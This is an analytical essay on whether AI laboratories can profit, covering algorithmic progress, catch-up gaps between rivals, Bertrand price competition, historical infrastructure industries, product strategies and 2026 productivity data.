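| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text, and it scored 10 points more than GPT-4o. The reasoning model o3 scored 22 points more than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. The models differ in other ways too, but it is hard to see how the older recipe alone could have produced this pattern. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also finds that the best score on a similar index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, roughly when reasoning models arrived.

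Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. The term covers any improvement in methods that gives more capability for the same computing power, or the same capability for less. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, less than outsiders had tended to assume. *My picture of the present in AI* gives an outside estimate that algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80% of overall progress, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Kaplan still called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, presumably because researchers need it to test their ideas.

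Pretraining also had more room to improve than Sutskever's division into ages suggests. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. The loss alone doesn't show how much of the improvement came from new methods and how much from larger training runs. If most of it came from new methods, research matters even more than Sutskever thought, though some of that research went into the pretraining recipe he considered nearly exhausted.

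### When the model absorbs the application

If training can teach a model a whole task, the model can also take over work that application companies do. Alexander Doria made this argument in *The Model is the Product* (March 2025). He thought applications would be "the first to be automated and disrupted". Investors at the time mostly assumed, like Valenzuela, that models would get cheaper and the applications built on them would earn the profits.

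An application company can build a web research tool by renting a general model and writing code that turns a question into searches, fetches and ranks pages, and asks the model for a summary. The programmer fixes the order of these steps in advance. For Deep Research, released in February 2025, OpenAI used reinforcement learning on browsing tasks so that the model decided what to search for, what to open and when to stop. Training replaced code that an application company would have written, and Doria expected most of the value to go to whoever did the training. Doria described the application companies' choice as "training or being trained on", since they were meanwhile showing model makers which tasks people would pay for.

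Doria's evidence was partly anecdotal. Claude 3.7 worked very well in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool, but badly in Cursor, another company's code editor, and Doria had seen several heavy users cancel their Cursor subscriptions. Doria also worked at Pleias, a small French company that trains models, and complained in the same essay that such companies struggled to raise money.

Doria quoted Naveen Rao, then a vice-president at the data company Databricks, who predicted that every maker of closed models would stop selling access to other developers within two to three years. That period has not quite ended, but the prediction has held up poorly so far. In March 2026, Altman was still planning to sell tokens by the meter. Doria had also taken the absence of OpenAI's Deep Research models from the developer market as an early sign of the shift, but OpenAI began selling them to developers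 in mid-2025. Model makers can evidently build an application and keep supplying its competitors.

Beckett (2026), a software engineer's blog post, takes nearly the opposite view, that a good model in an excellent harness would beat an excellent model in a mediocre one. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its work and shows the results to the user. Beckett gave Google's Gemini as an example of strong models held back by weak tools. Claude Code fits both views, because Anthropic makes both the model and the harness. Beckett and Doria agree that a general model with nothing built around it or trained into it is a weak product.

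Training can also help application companies. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and news information, argues in a technical report that many institutions could match the best models by training open-weight ones further. If so, Doria was right that training matters but assumed too quickly that today's model makers would be the ones to profit.

### How long a lead lasts

A new method can support a lasting company only if rivals can't copy it quickly. Algorithmic progress makes this harder to judge, because a better method helps the leader build something new and also helps followers match last year's results more cheaply. The gap between the leader's launch date and its rivals' gives a rough measure of how long they take to catch up.

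| New capability | Prominent early product | A rival's counterpart | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning through reinforcement learning | OpenAI's o1, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months |
| Coding agent in a terminal window | Claude Code, February 2025 | OpenAI's Codex CLI, April 2025 | 2 months |
| Video with synchronised sound | Google's Veo 3, May 2025 | OpenAI's Sora 2, September 2025 | 4 months |
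| Real-time world at 720p and 24 frames a second | Google's Genie 3, August 2025 | Runway's GWM-1, December 2025 | 4 months |

Runway followed other companies in both video changes. It added sound to its clips about seven months after Veo 3, in the same week it launched GWM-1, according to *Runway releases its first world model*. World Labs had shown its real-time model two months before GWM-1.

The short gaps don't show that the later products were as good. Two months after Deep Research came out, *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources* (2025) stated that no open-weight model came close to that kind of built-in search. Real-time worlds also differ a good deal. GWM Worlds 2 draws up to about ten times as many pixels each second as Microsoft's version, which runs at a little over 10 frames a second and 640 × 360 pixels, according to Microsoft's *WHAM*. A short gap also doesn't prove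 copying, since several laboratories may have been working on the same idea at once. But a rival that had the same idea independently is as bad as an imitator for a company that hopes to be alone in its market.

Another approach is to estimate how fast the computing power needed to match an existing model falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated that it fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, a rival that starts six months later needs only between a quarter and an eighth as much computing power. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post objected that the result depended on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose makers had used enormous computing power to make up for inefficient methods. Without those models, the commenter expected a figure close to earlier estimates, which the post puts at about threefold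 a year. Rivals would then have to wait considerably longer for the same savings in computing power, though the wait would still be short compared with the timescales of power stations.

Secrecy may lengthen some leads. Sutskever declined to explain his ideas about how models could learn more like people, telling Patel that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* gives stronger evidence of this. Anthropic let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examine its research, then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is hard to reconcile with Valenzuela's statement that there are no secrets. But Sutskever expects that when a product based on a breakthrough appears, rivals won't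 know how it works but will know that "something different is possible", and will start looking.

Launch dates can also understate a laboratory's lead. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan's charts included three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026, and the November model scored well above the company's best public one. An unreleased model earns nothing directly, but it may help the laboratory's researchers build the next one.

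A company could also sustain itself through a series of short leads. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a report on a reasoning model, attributes progress to "the ability to continually improve" instead of to any single model. Whether this is profitable depends on how long each lead lasts, how much extra profit it brings and how much the research costs. If a method costs $1 billion to find and the lead lasts four months, the company has to earn an extra $250 million a month to break even. If one important method is found each year, a company that finds all of them has the market to itself for four months a year, while three equally good companies taking turns would each have it for four months every three years.

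Short leads are therefore worth much more if customers stay after rivals catch up. Sutskever thinks companies could keep them by specialising. One company might spend heavily on making its AI excellent at litigation, another might do the same in a different field, and neither would want to repeat the other's investment. Patel objected that an AI able to learn any job as a person does could learn all of them at once, so the first company to build one might leave no niches for others. Sutskever called this a valid argument, but his intuition was that it would not happen. He pointed out that when one company has made an advance, others have so far eventually produced something similar and pushed prices down. If present methods stall, he expects AI companies to have enormous revenue but perhaps not profits, because they will have to work hard to differentiate themselves.

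## The case that model makers must sell more than models

If AI laboratories end up with enormous revenue but little profit, as Sutskever thinks they might, they will need something better to sell. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Akash Kapur, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, took up this problem in *Up the Stack* in July 2026. They agree with Valenzuela that models are largely interchangeable, and they doubt that selling access to them can ever pay for the data centres. But they don't expect the model makers to fade away, because they think the laboratories can move up the stack by selling finished products, services and agents instead of bare access to a model.

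Their argument is about a future market. In 2026 each laboratory was still spending more than its revenue on training the next model. Narayanan and Kapur expect this cycle to slow eventually, and they consider the laboratories' current losses and growth poor guides to what comes afterwards. They also distinguish the value that AI creates, which they expect to be "unfathomably large", from the share the laboratories can keep.

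### Two sellers and a price war

The pessimistic half of the argument relies on a result in economics named after the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. If two firms make the same product at the same cost, and buyers always choose the lower price, competition drives the price down to the cost of producing one more unit.

Suppose sellers A and B each spend $2 on computing to produce a million tokens, and customers buy a billion of these batches a year. (These figures are invented.) Both sellers charge $5 and serve half the market, so each makes $3 on 500 million batches, or $1.5 billion. If A cuts its price to $4.99 and customers will switch for a cent, A gets the whole market and makes $2.99 billion. B then makes nothing, so it cuts its price to $4.98. The cuts continue until the price is within a cent or two of $2. At $2.01, each seller makes $5 million a year.

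Now suppose each seller also spends $1 billion a year on training. At $5 it makes a profit of $500 million, and at $2.01 it loses $995 million. The training bill doesn't stop the price war, because a seller has already spent that money by the time it sets a price. Any sale above $2 helps cover the bill, so a seller does better to cut its price towards $2 than to lose the customer. Both sellers would be better off at $5, but neither can keep the price there alone.

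A cost of switching changes the result. Say that one of A's customers uses 100,000 batches a year and would have to pay engineers $50,000 to adapt its software to B's model and test it. Spread over a year's use, that comes to 50 cents a batch. B loses money on any offer below $2, so A can charge this customer up to $2.50 before leaving becomes worthwhile. In symbols, A can keep the customer as long as

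p ≤ c + S/Q

where p is A's price, c is the cost of a batch, S is the cost of switching and Q is the number of batches over which the customer spreads that cost. If every customer were like this one, each seller would make 50 cents on 500 million batches, or $250 million, which is a quarter of its training bill. To recover the whole bill it would need a margin of $2 a batch. Switching would then have to cost this customer $200,000, as much as it costs to produce all the tokens the customer uses in a year.

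Under the formula, the protection also weakens as customers use more tokens, because Q grows while S may stay the same. The heaviest users therefore have the most reason to leave. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars (Taboga, 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*). Sellers may also give up part of their later margin in opening discounts, because they know customers will find it hard to leave once they sign up.

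Narayanan and Kapur think selling access to models fits Bertrand's conditions unusually well. At least three laboratories have stayed at the frontier with similar models and similar costs. These laboratories can all serve the same customers over the internet, and weaker but cheaper models would undercut any agreement to keep prices high. Narayanan and Kapur also think switching costs are minimal, because routing software can send a request to any provider.

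This last condition is doubtful. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) cites tests in which rewording an instruction without changing its meaning changed which model performed best. A company that has tuned hundreds of instructions to one model would have to retest them on another. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that shared protocols for connecting models to tools only partly lower switching costs, and that switching can become harder even while token prices fall.

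Bertrand's result also assumes that either seller could serve the whole market. When the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, demand exceeded its computing capacity within days and it paused new subscriptions, as Taboga reports. A seller can charge well above cost when its rivals have no spare capacity. This may explain why margins have risen, contrary to the theory. Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) described a market close to Bertrand competition, in which prices barely covered the cost of running the models. By mid-2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's gross margin on inference above 70%, according to Qiu's *The Year the Commodity Layer Ate the Stack*. Narayanan and Kapur expect new data centres and better algorithms to relieve the shortage of computing capacity. They could be right, but they don't say when, so a few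 years of high margins wouldn't disprove their view.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that, across 18 models, a 1% higher training cost went with a 0.43% higher inference price. Sellers may be recovering part of what they spent on training, or models that cost more to train may also cost more to run.

### Can volume make up for thin margins?

Narayanan and Kapur argue that AI companies with thin margins could not sell enough to recover their investment. They cite estimates that companies will invest $4–8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. To recover $4 trillion over five years, the industry would need $800 billion a year in net profit. At a 5% net margin, that requires $16 trillion in annual revenue. Recovering $8 trillion would require $32 trillion a year, about a quarter of the world's annual output.

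The division is correct, but the method overstates the problem. Net profit is what remains after a company deducts all its costs, including depreciation, the yearly charge for equipment wearing out. If a company writes off its data centres over five years and still reports a 5% net margin, its revenue has already covered the investment, so recovering it again from the 5% counts the data centres twice. If depreciation took 40 cents of each dollar of revenue (another invented figure), revenue of $2–4 trillion a year would be enough.

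The consultancy Bain estimated that AI firms' annual revenue in 2030 would fall about $800 billion short of what they need, according to *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (Kshirsagar and Chen, 2025). Kshirsagar and Chen raise the shortfall to more than $1.5 trillion because they think AI chips last only one to three years, whereas companies spread the cost over five or six. A company that buys $30 billion of chips and spreads the cost over six years records $5 billion a year. If the chips last three years, the real cost is $10 billion a year. The higher estimate is less secure than Bain's because part of the evidence for such short chip lives is a claim by one anonymous Google engineer.

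The case for selling products built on models doesn't depend on any of these totals. If competition pushes the price of tokens down to the cost of producing them, model makers can't recover the cost of training, however many tokens they sell.

### Six industries that built infrastructure

Narayanan and Kapur also look for precedents in railways, electricity, telecoms, airlines, cloud computing and chip making. In the first four, they find that the builders earned thin margins or went bankrupt, while most of the benefit went to others.

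American railways returned an estimated 15% a year on capital through 1860, counting both direct and indirect returns. Then capacity caught up with demand, and many companies failed. Catalini's *No, Anthropic Won't Be the Only Company Left* cites estimates for 1890 that put the railways' private return at 3.5% a year and the return to society at 48%. According to Narayanan and Kapur, telecoms capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years during the boom of the late 1990s, prices crashed, and about $2 trillion of stock-market value disappeared. Airlines typically keep 2–4% of their revenue as profit, which is often less than their capital costs them.

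Cloud computing and chip making are partial exceptions. Cloud companies rent out computers, which sounds like a commodity business, but they added databases and other services that customers build software around. They also charge for moving data out and give discounts to customers who commit to spending a certain amount. The chipmaker TSMC instead came close to a monopoly in the most advanced chips. Narayanan and Kapur conclude that an infrastructure company can keep good margins only if it starts to work like a software company or dominates its market.

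People who make this case consider business software a better example for AI labs to follow. Its sellers have kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades, because an extra copy costs almost nothing, customers find it hard to switch, and a program can earn money for many years after it is written. Selling access to an AI model has few of these advantages, because every answer uses computing time and a newer model can make the old one obsolete within months.

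Six cases are too few to establish a law, especially when two are exceptions. Those two are the computing industries closest to AI, so the record is somewhat more encouraging for AI labs than four failures out of six suggest.

### Who earned what from electricity

For electricity, the record looks different for the companies that generated power, the manufacturers that equipped them and the factories that bought it.

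Samuel Insull's utility empire collapsed in 1932 and cost investors more than $2 billion, according to Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. The indebted holding companies failed, but most of the local utilities beneath them kept running. The survivors had a long period of secure, regulated returns. American Affairs' *How Will Data Centers Pay for Power?* describes this model as "spend more, make more", since profit depends on the capital invested, not on how useful the electricity is. According to Phenomenal World (2026), the certainty of these returns led utilities to build ahead of demand, which lowered prices in the 1950s and 1960s.

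Equipment makers had no such ceiling. General Electric and Westinghouse sold generators and motors across the country and controlled many of the patents. In 1926 the US Supreme Court allowed General Electric to set the price at which Westinghouse sold light bulbs made under its patents. The business was risky, and Westinghouse went into receivership in 1907, but the survivors could profit from every utility's expansion. Nvidia holds a similar position today. Taboga reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026.

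The largest gains from electricity went to its users. A factory that raised its output by a quarter paid only for the electricity it used, and the utility had no claim on the value of the extra output. Factory owners had to share their gains with workers, through the higher wages of the 1920s, and with buyers, because competition made them pass on some of the savings.

An AI laboratory combines two of these roles. It sells metered output like a generating company and develops the technology, as General Electric did. But it usually lacks General Electric's legal protection. Catalini argues that AI models are hard to protect and easy to learn from, so profits tend to go to whoever controls something scarcer, such as chips, private data or customers.

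### Kshirsagar's objection

Mihir Kshirsagar, a former antitrust litigator who directs Princeton's technology policy clinic, argues instead that legal and structural limits, more than competition, kept the owners of railways, power stations and telecoms networks from capturing the value they created. Railways and utilities had to charge regulated rates. They had little idea which of their customers were doing well or why, and they had trouble entering their customers' businesses, since running a power station teaches a company little about running a textile mill.

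AI suppliers face much weaker limits than the utilities did. No regulator caps the price of tokens. A company that hosts models can see from usage which applications are growing, and Microsoft and Google already sell software that competes with those applications. Kshirsagar expects the large cloud companies to benefit most, because labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic depend on them for computing power. If regulation was what kept the utilities' profits down, AI suppliers may be able to keep far more profit.

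The two explanations fit different industries. Kshirsagar notes that the US began to regulate railways in 1887 but did not do so effectively for nearly two decades. By then, according to Catalini, the Panic of 1893 had pushed more than 100 railway companies into receivership after years of overbuilding, debt and price wars. Price controls can't explain those failures, the fibre-optic bust, or why airline profits stayed thin after the US stopped controlling air fares in 1978. But Buck's *Railroad Regulation Reinterpreted* attributes the present profitability of American railways to deregulation in the 1970s and 1980s. Mergers had also left them with fewer competitors, so it is hard to say how much deregulation alone would have helped.

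Electricity fits Kshirsagar's explanation best. A local utility had customers who could not go elsewhere, and it would presumably have charged them more if regulators had allowed it. Insull had argued for state regulation as early as 1898 because it came with protection from competitors. Broadly, competition ruined the builders who fought over the same customers, while regulation restrained those who had a territory to themselves. Model makers today are fighting over the same customers, as the first group did. Kshirsagar's objection becomes important if they succeed in moving up the stack, because the move is meant to win customers who can't easily leave, and no regulator is in place to limit what those customers pay.

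### What the laboratories could sell instead

The first step beyond selling access to models is selling products such as ChatGPT and Claude Code. ChatGPT has long brought OpenAI more revenue than model access has. The next step is business software with AI built in, which can draw on a company's own documents. Model makers also sell deployment services, in which their engineers or a partner consultancy redesign how a client works.

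Narayanan and Kapur put "digital workers" at the top, meaning agents that a company treats as staff. They name Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, as perhaps the first from a major laboratory. A seller of digital workers competes for the money companies spend on wages, which is far more than they spend on software. An agent that works with every team would also pick up knowledge that nobody has written down, and its employer might be unable to dismiss it. Narayanan and Kapur expect companies to resist digital workers for this reason.

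The laboratory can still charge by the token at any of these levels, but what matters is how hard its product would be for the customer to replace. The essay describes four ways to keep customers and one way to charge them more.

| Method | How it works | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Memory, documents and workflows build up around the AI | Much company data sits in Salesforce, Workday or SAP, and open standards could make agents easy to swap |
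| Ecosystem | Outside developers build on the platform, or customers' data improves it | OpenAI's store for custom chatbots was unsuccessful, and companies are wary of sharing data |
| Contracts and bundles | Multi-year deals, prepaid credits, AI included with other software | Buyers can insist on the right to move, and bundling suits companies that already sell software |
| Habit and trust | Staff learn one tool, lose the skill of working without it or grow attached to it | The attachment may be to a particular model, as when users made OpenAI bring back GPT-4o |
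| Charging for results | A fee for each problem solved | Results are hard to measure and both sides can cheat |

In the worked example, the first four methods raise S, the cost of switching. Charging for results instead lets the seller ask for a share of what the customer gains, which no electric utility could do. But a fee for each resolved complaint gives customers a reason to combine several complaints into one, and the seller a reason to close complaints it hasn't resolved. Narayanan and Kapur think such pricing is unlikely in the short term.

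Taboga adds legal assurance to the reasons customers stay. Banks, hospitals and public bodies need a supplier that will take responsibility for security and can be held to a contract. A model file that anyone can download, however good the model, doesn't come with such a supplier.

The biggest obstacle is that other companies already have the customers, and are protected by the switching costs that AI laboratories hope to create for themselves. Microsoft includes its Copilot assistant in its office software, and Google does the same with Gemini. The AI can look free to a business that already pays for the software, and the seller can bring it up when the contract is due for renewal. OpenAI and Anthropic have to win a separate budget, often while renting computers from the same competitors.

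Share prices give this view some support. Taboga compared them before and after the release of Kimi K3, which was close to the best American models. Two Chinese companies that depend heavily on their own models fell most, Zhipu AI by 35.1% and MiniMax by 17.1%. Alibaba and Tencent, which also train models but have large businesses in other fields, fell only 0.7% and 1.3%. Taboga concludes that a company's exposure depends on what it owns besides the model. But war news and company results also moved markets during the three days studied. Alibaba's model division could also have lost just as much value without much effect on the group's share price, although even then its other businesses would have helped the group withstand the loss.

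### If one laboratory gets far ahead

The argument assumes that progress will slow and that the laboratories will stay roughly level, and neither is certain. Kshirsagar and Chen made a similar assumption in October 2025, when they wrote that capabilities were reaching a plateau. The results of 2026, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, have made that judgement out of date. Narayanan and Kapur consider a "hard takeoff", in which AI that improves itself gives one laboratory a lead the others cannot close. They call it highly implausible and leave the reasons to a longer paper.

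Korinek and Vipra describe how a laboratory with better models than its rivals could use them to do its research faster, and so build still better models. If further progress does not become difficult too quickly, the leader pulls further and further away. They also point out that rising training costs reduce the number of companies that a market of a given size can support.

The gap between the leader and a rival can matter even if the rival doesn't slow down. Suppose the rival is four months behind, a typical gap between recent launches. At a steady pace, the leader's model is four months of progress ahead. If AI systems that do research then let the leader make a year's progress every month, the same four-month gap amounts to four years of progress at the old pace. The two products are no longer alike, so Bertrand's result doesn't apply, and the leader can charge for the difference until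 its rival speeds up in the same way.

In November 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) predicted this kind of acceleration. Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and then to improve so much in a single year that it equals the best experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reported two researchers' odds of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil put them at about 20% and Daniel Kokotajlo at more than 50%.

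Several laboratories could progress rapidly together, so neither figure is the chance that one of them wins. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026 that about a third of the computing power coming online that year was for OpenAI and Anthropic. Two laboratories with similar resources could both accelerate and still undercut each other. But even the more sceptical researcher puts the chance of an explosion at one in five, which is too high to leave out of a forecast of the industry. Narayanan and Kapur answer that many investors and policymakers can't bet on a takeoff and must plan for a world without one. That is sensible advice, but it makes their forecast conditional on the takeoff not happening.

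Past leads in model quality have been short. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had surpassed the original GPT-4. Taboga, writing in October 2026, saw no sign that the best closed models were pulling away from open-weight ones. However, these comparisons cover only released models, and Anthropic was by then holding back stronger ones.

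Catalini doubts that even a large lead would give one laboratory control of the market. Much of the economy only needs a model that is good enough, and beyond that point customers care more about cost and how well the model fits their work. The customers who would pay most for extra capability include governments, which can demand access or nationalise a company that becomes too powerful.

A laboratory that got far ahead could sell tokens at a high price, much as TSMC does with advanced chips. It might also prefer not to sell access to its best model at all, since some of its customers compete with its products. Nathan Lambert, whom Narayanan and Kapur cite, expects frontier laboratories to let sales of model access decline to protect more profitable products. Laboratories could therefore move up the stack either because they are evenly matched and earn too little from tokens, or because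 one is far ahead and may earn more by using its model than by selling access to it.

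## Does AI pass the tests of a general-purpose technology?

Even a laboratory far ahead of its rivals needs uses for its model that are worth paying for. Valenzuela, Altman, and Narayanan and Kapur disagree about which companies will profit from AI, but they all expect it to spread through the economy and produce its gains there, as a general-purpose technology would. Such a technology must be widely used, keep improving and lead its users to further inventions. By late 2026 AI was clearly improving. Whether it also met the tests of wide use and further invention depends on how much a firm must change before it counts as using AI.

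### How many firms use AI, and how deeply

Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17 to 20% of American businesses used AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The consultancy McKinsey put the share at 88% in November 2025. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the gap to the mix of firms in each survey. The Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of 200,000 firms, very few of them large corporations, while large corporations make up much of McKinsey's sample.

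Estimates of AI use also depend on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services". Since then it has asked about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) cites a comparison in which 7% of firms reported using AI under the narrow question and 17% under the broad one. Much of the apparent jump from 10% in September 2025 to about 18% at the end of the year therefore comes from the new question. But reported use was also growing under the old question, from only 4.6% at the start of 2024, according to Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group.

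The first three rows below come from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which analyses a supplement to the Census survey that asked what firms did with AI. The last two come from a Gallup poll that Baily and colleagues cite.

| Measure of use in the United States | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI in any business function | 18% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
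| Firms using AI in four or more functions | about 8% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| Workers who have used AI at work | 50% | Last quarter of 2025 |
| Workers who use AI at work every day | 13% | Last quarter of 2025 |

The 8% follows from the finding that 57% of the firms using AI had it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing. Counting functions is a crude way to measure depth, because a bank that has rebuilt its lending around AI would count as a shallow user, while a firm whose staff try a chatbot in five departments would count as a deep one. But other evidence also suggests that most firms' use of AI is shallow. Two-thirds of the firms using AI used it only to help workers with their existing tasks. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr noted in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (Barr, 2026) that most AI users in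 McKinsey's survey were still experimenting or running pilots.

Usage records show firms using AI more over time. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues examined the accounts of organisations that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's workplace product, in *How Organizations Use AI* (2026). The number of tokens the product generated for these organisations rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Customers who had signed up by June 2025 accounted for about half of the increase, because their use nearly quadrupled. OpenAI employed or paid all five researchers, and tokens measure the length of the answers, not their value. Still, firms probably wouldn't have increased their use so much if they had found the product useless.

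AI has spread quickly but has not yet changed most firms much. Barr cites an estimate that generative AI entered American workplaces about as fast as the personal computer did. Personal computers also took years to raise productivity after businesses adopted them.

### Improvement and further inventions

For productivity, improvement has to mean getting more from the same spending, so a model that scores higher only because it cost ten times as much to train doesn't qualify. Baily and colleagues give two measures of this kind of improvement. In 2007 a $349 graphics processor could do 0.3 trillion calculations a second, and in 2024 a $299 one could do 15.1 trillion, which means the price of a given amount of computing fell by about 24% a year for 17 years. Better methods also halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months through 2024.

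Baily and colleagues count ChatGPT among the inventions that generative AI prompted, because people had previously needed a program or a developers' website to use OpenAI's models. They also list coding agents, assistants built into office software, and tools that connect models to robots. Most of these products came from AI and software companies. Inventions made by users in other fields are stronger evidence that AI is a general-purpose technology.

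Castellacci describes one at the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. In 2025 KPMG gave 200,000 pages of its records of past software migrations to an AI assistant that SAP sells with its business software. Consultants could then use the assistant to find out which conversions were safe and which customisations tended to break. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about 90 minutes a day. KPMG did not train a model, and most of the work was deciding which of three million documents to include.

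Patents are easier to count than projects like this, but they are limited evidence that AI helps its users invent. Baily and colleagues report that an index of AI-related American patents began climbing in 2018, soon rose 50% and has stayed near that level since 2019. The rise therefore came before ChatGPT, and a patent on a better model reflects an improvement in AI rather than an invention by its users. The same economists also searched companies' conference calls and found that the number of public companies mentioning AI near words such as "research" or "discover" jumped in 2023 to about 60 a quarter. That is a small share of listed companies, and executives have reasons to mention AI whether or not it helps their researchers.

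### Lightbulb, dynamo or microscope

A technology can be useful everywhere and still raise growth only for a while. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, an earlier and longer version of their study, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) asked whether generative AI is more like the light bulb, the electric dynamo or the microscope. Each implies a different path of growth. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose output per hour would grow by 1.5% a year without AI.

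If AI is a lightbulb, it makes each firm that adopts it more productive once. Suppose the gain is 10% and a tenth of the economy adopts AI each year. Annual growth in output per hour rises from 1.5% to about 2.5% for ten years, then falls back to 1.5% once every firm has adopted it. Output per hour stays 10% higher than it would have been without AI.

If AI is like the dynamo, it is a general-purpose technology, and users keep finding new uses for it. Suppose they make another invention worth 10% every five years, and each takes ten years to spread. From the sixth year on, two inventions are spreading at once, so growth runs at about 3.5% until the inventions stop.

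The microscope belongs to a third category, the invention in the method of invention, which raises the rate at which people find new ideas. If AI made all research a fifth more productive, annual growth might rise from 1.5% to 1.8%. That is less than the lightbulb's 2.5%, but the increase continues after the lightbulb's market is full. After about 32 years, the microscope's cumulative gain would exceed the lightbulb's 10%. If new ideas became harder to find in the meantime, this would take longer or never happen.

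Baily and colleagues find signs that generative AI is both a dynamo and a microscope. In 2025 they considered continuing improvement the clearest of the three marks and wide adoption the hardest to establish. To support the comparison with a microscope, they list ways AI can help researchers, such as repairing imperfect images, analysing large bodies of text and drafting grant applications. Direct measurements of faster research were scarce. Early drafts of their paper cited a study that seemed to measure such a gain among materials scientists, but its author's institution later questioned whether the study was genuine.

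Better evidence came in November 2026, when Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. AI has clearly helped with research, but a proof doesn't show whether such systems can uncover the laws behind natural phenomena, which Baily and colleagues treat as undecided. AI also may not speed up all research equally, because a computer can check a proof within hours or days, whereas a new drug has to go through years of trials.

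Even if generative AI resembles the dynamo or the microscope, it might not raise the reported growth rate. Earlier digital technologies, including older kinds of AI, contributed to the growth of recent decades, and their effect may be fading. Baily and colleagues point out that generative AI would have to replace that contribution before it could raise growth. The abstract of their *Generative AI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) describes the time frame for a sustained gain as "lengthy".

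### Why productivity can fall before it rises

Productivity statistics can also miss a gain while firms are preparing for it. Firms have to spend heavily on complementary innovation, such as retraining staff and redesigning work, and national accounts mostly don't count the results as output. Measured productivity therefore dips before it climbs, a pattern the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve.

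A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who each make $100,000 worth of goods a year. In the second and third years, it assigns ten of them to reorganise the firm around AI. In the fourth year, the ten return to production, and the reorganisation makes all 100 workers 15% more productive.

| Year | Workers making goods | Workers reorganising | Measured output per worker | Output per worker, counting the reorganisation |
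|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | $115,000 | $115,000 |

The last column values the ten workers' reorganising at what they would otherwise have produced. Statisticians would have counted a new warehouse as output, but they don't count a better way of working, so measured productivity falls by 10% in the second year. It then jumps by 28% in the fourth, though the firm has really improved by 15%. Broader measures, which compare output with equipment as well as labour, also overstate the later gain in efficiency, because part of it is a return on two years of reorganising that the accounts don't include as investment.

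Syverson writes that for earlier technologies, measured productivity growth could understate true growth for well over a decade. Slow measured growth therefore doesn't prove that AI has failed. But it doesn't show that the investment is working either, because a firm that wasted the two years would have the same dip, just without the later rise.

A reader of Syverson's essay objected that the gains from electricity didn't rise smoothly, because a factory gained little until its owner rebuilt it and then gained a lot at once. That fits the history of individual factories, but owners rebuilt at different times, so the national figures could still rise gradually. AI may work the same way, with a few firms gaining a lot while the average barely moves.

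### The productivity figures of 2026

American output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). A month earlier, Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported a first estimate of 3.6%, and the size of the revision shows that a single quarter's figure is weak evidence. Over the full year, productivity rose 2.4%. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by an average of 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and 2.2% since 1947. Growth has therefore recovered to roughly its long-run average, and economists disagree about how much of the recovery is due to AI.

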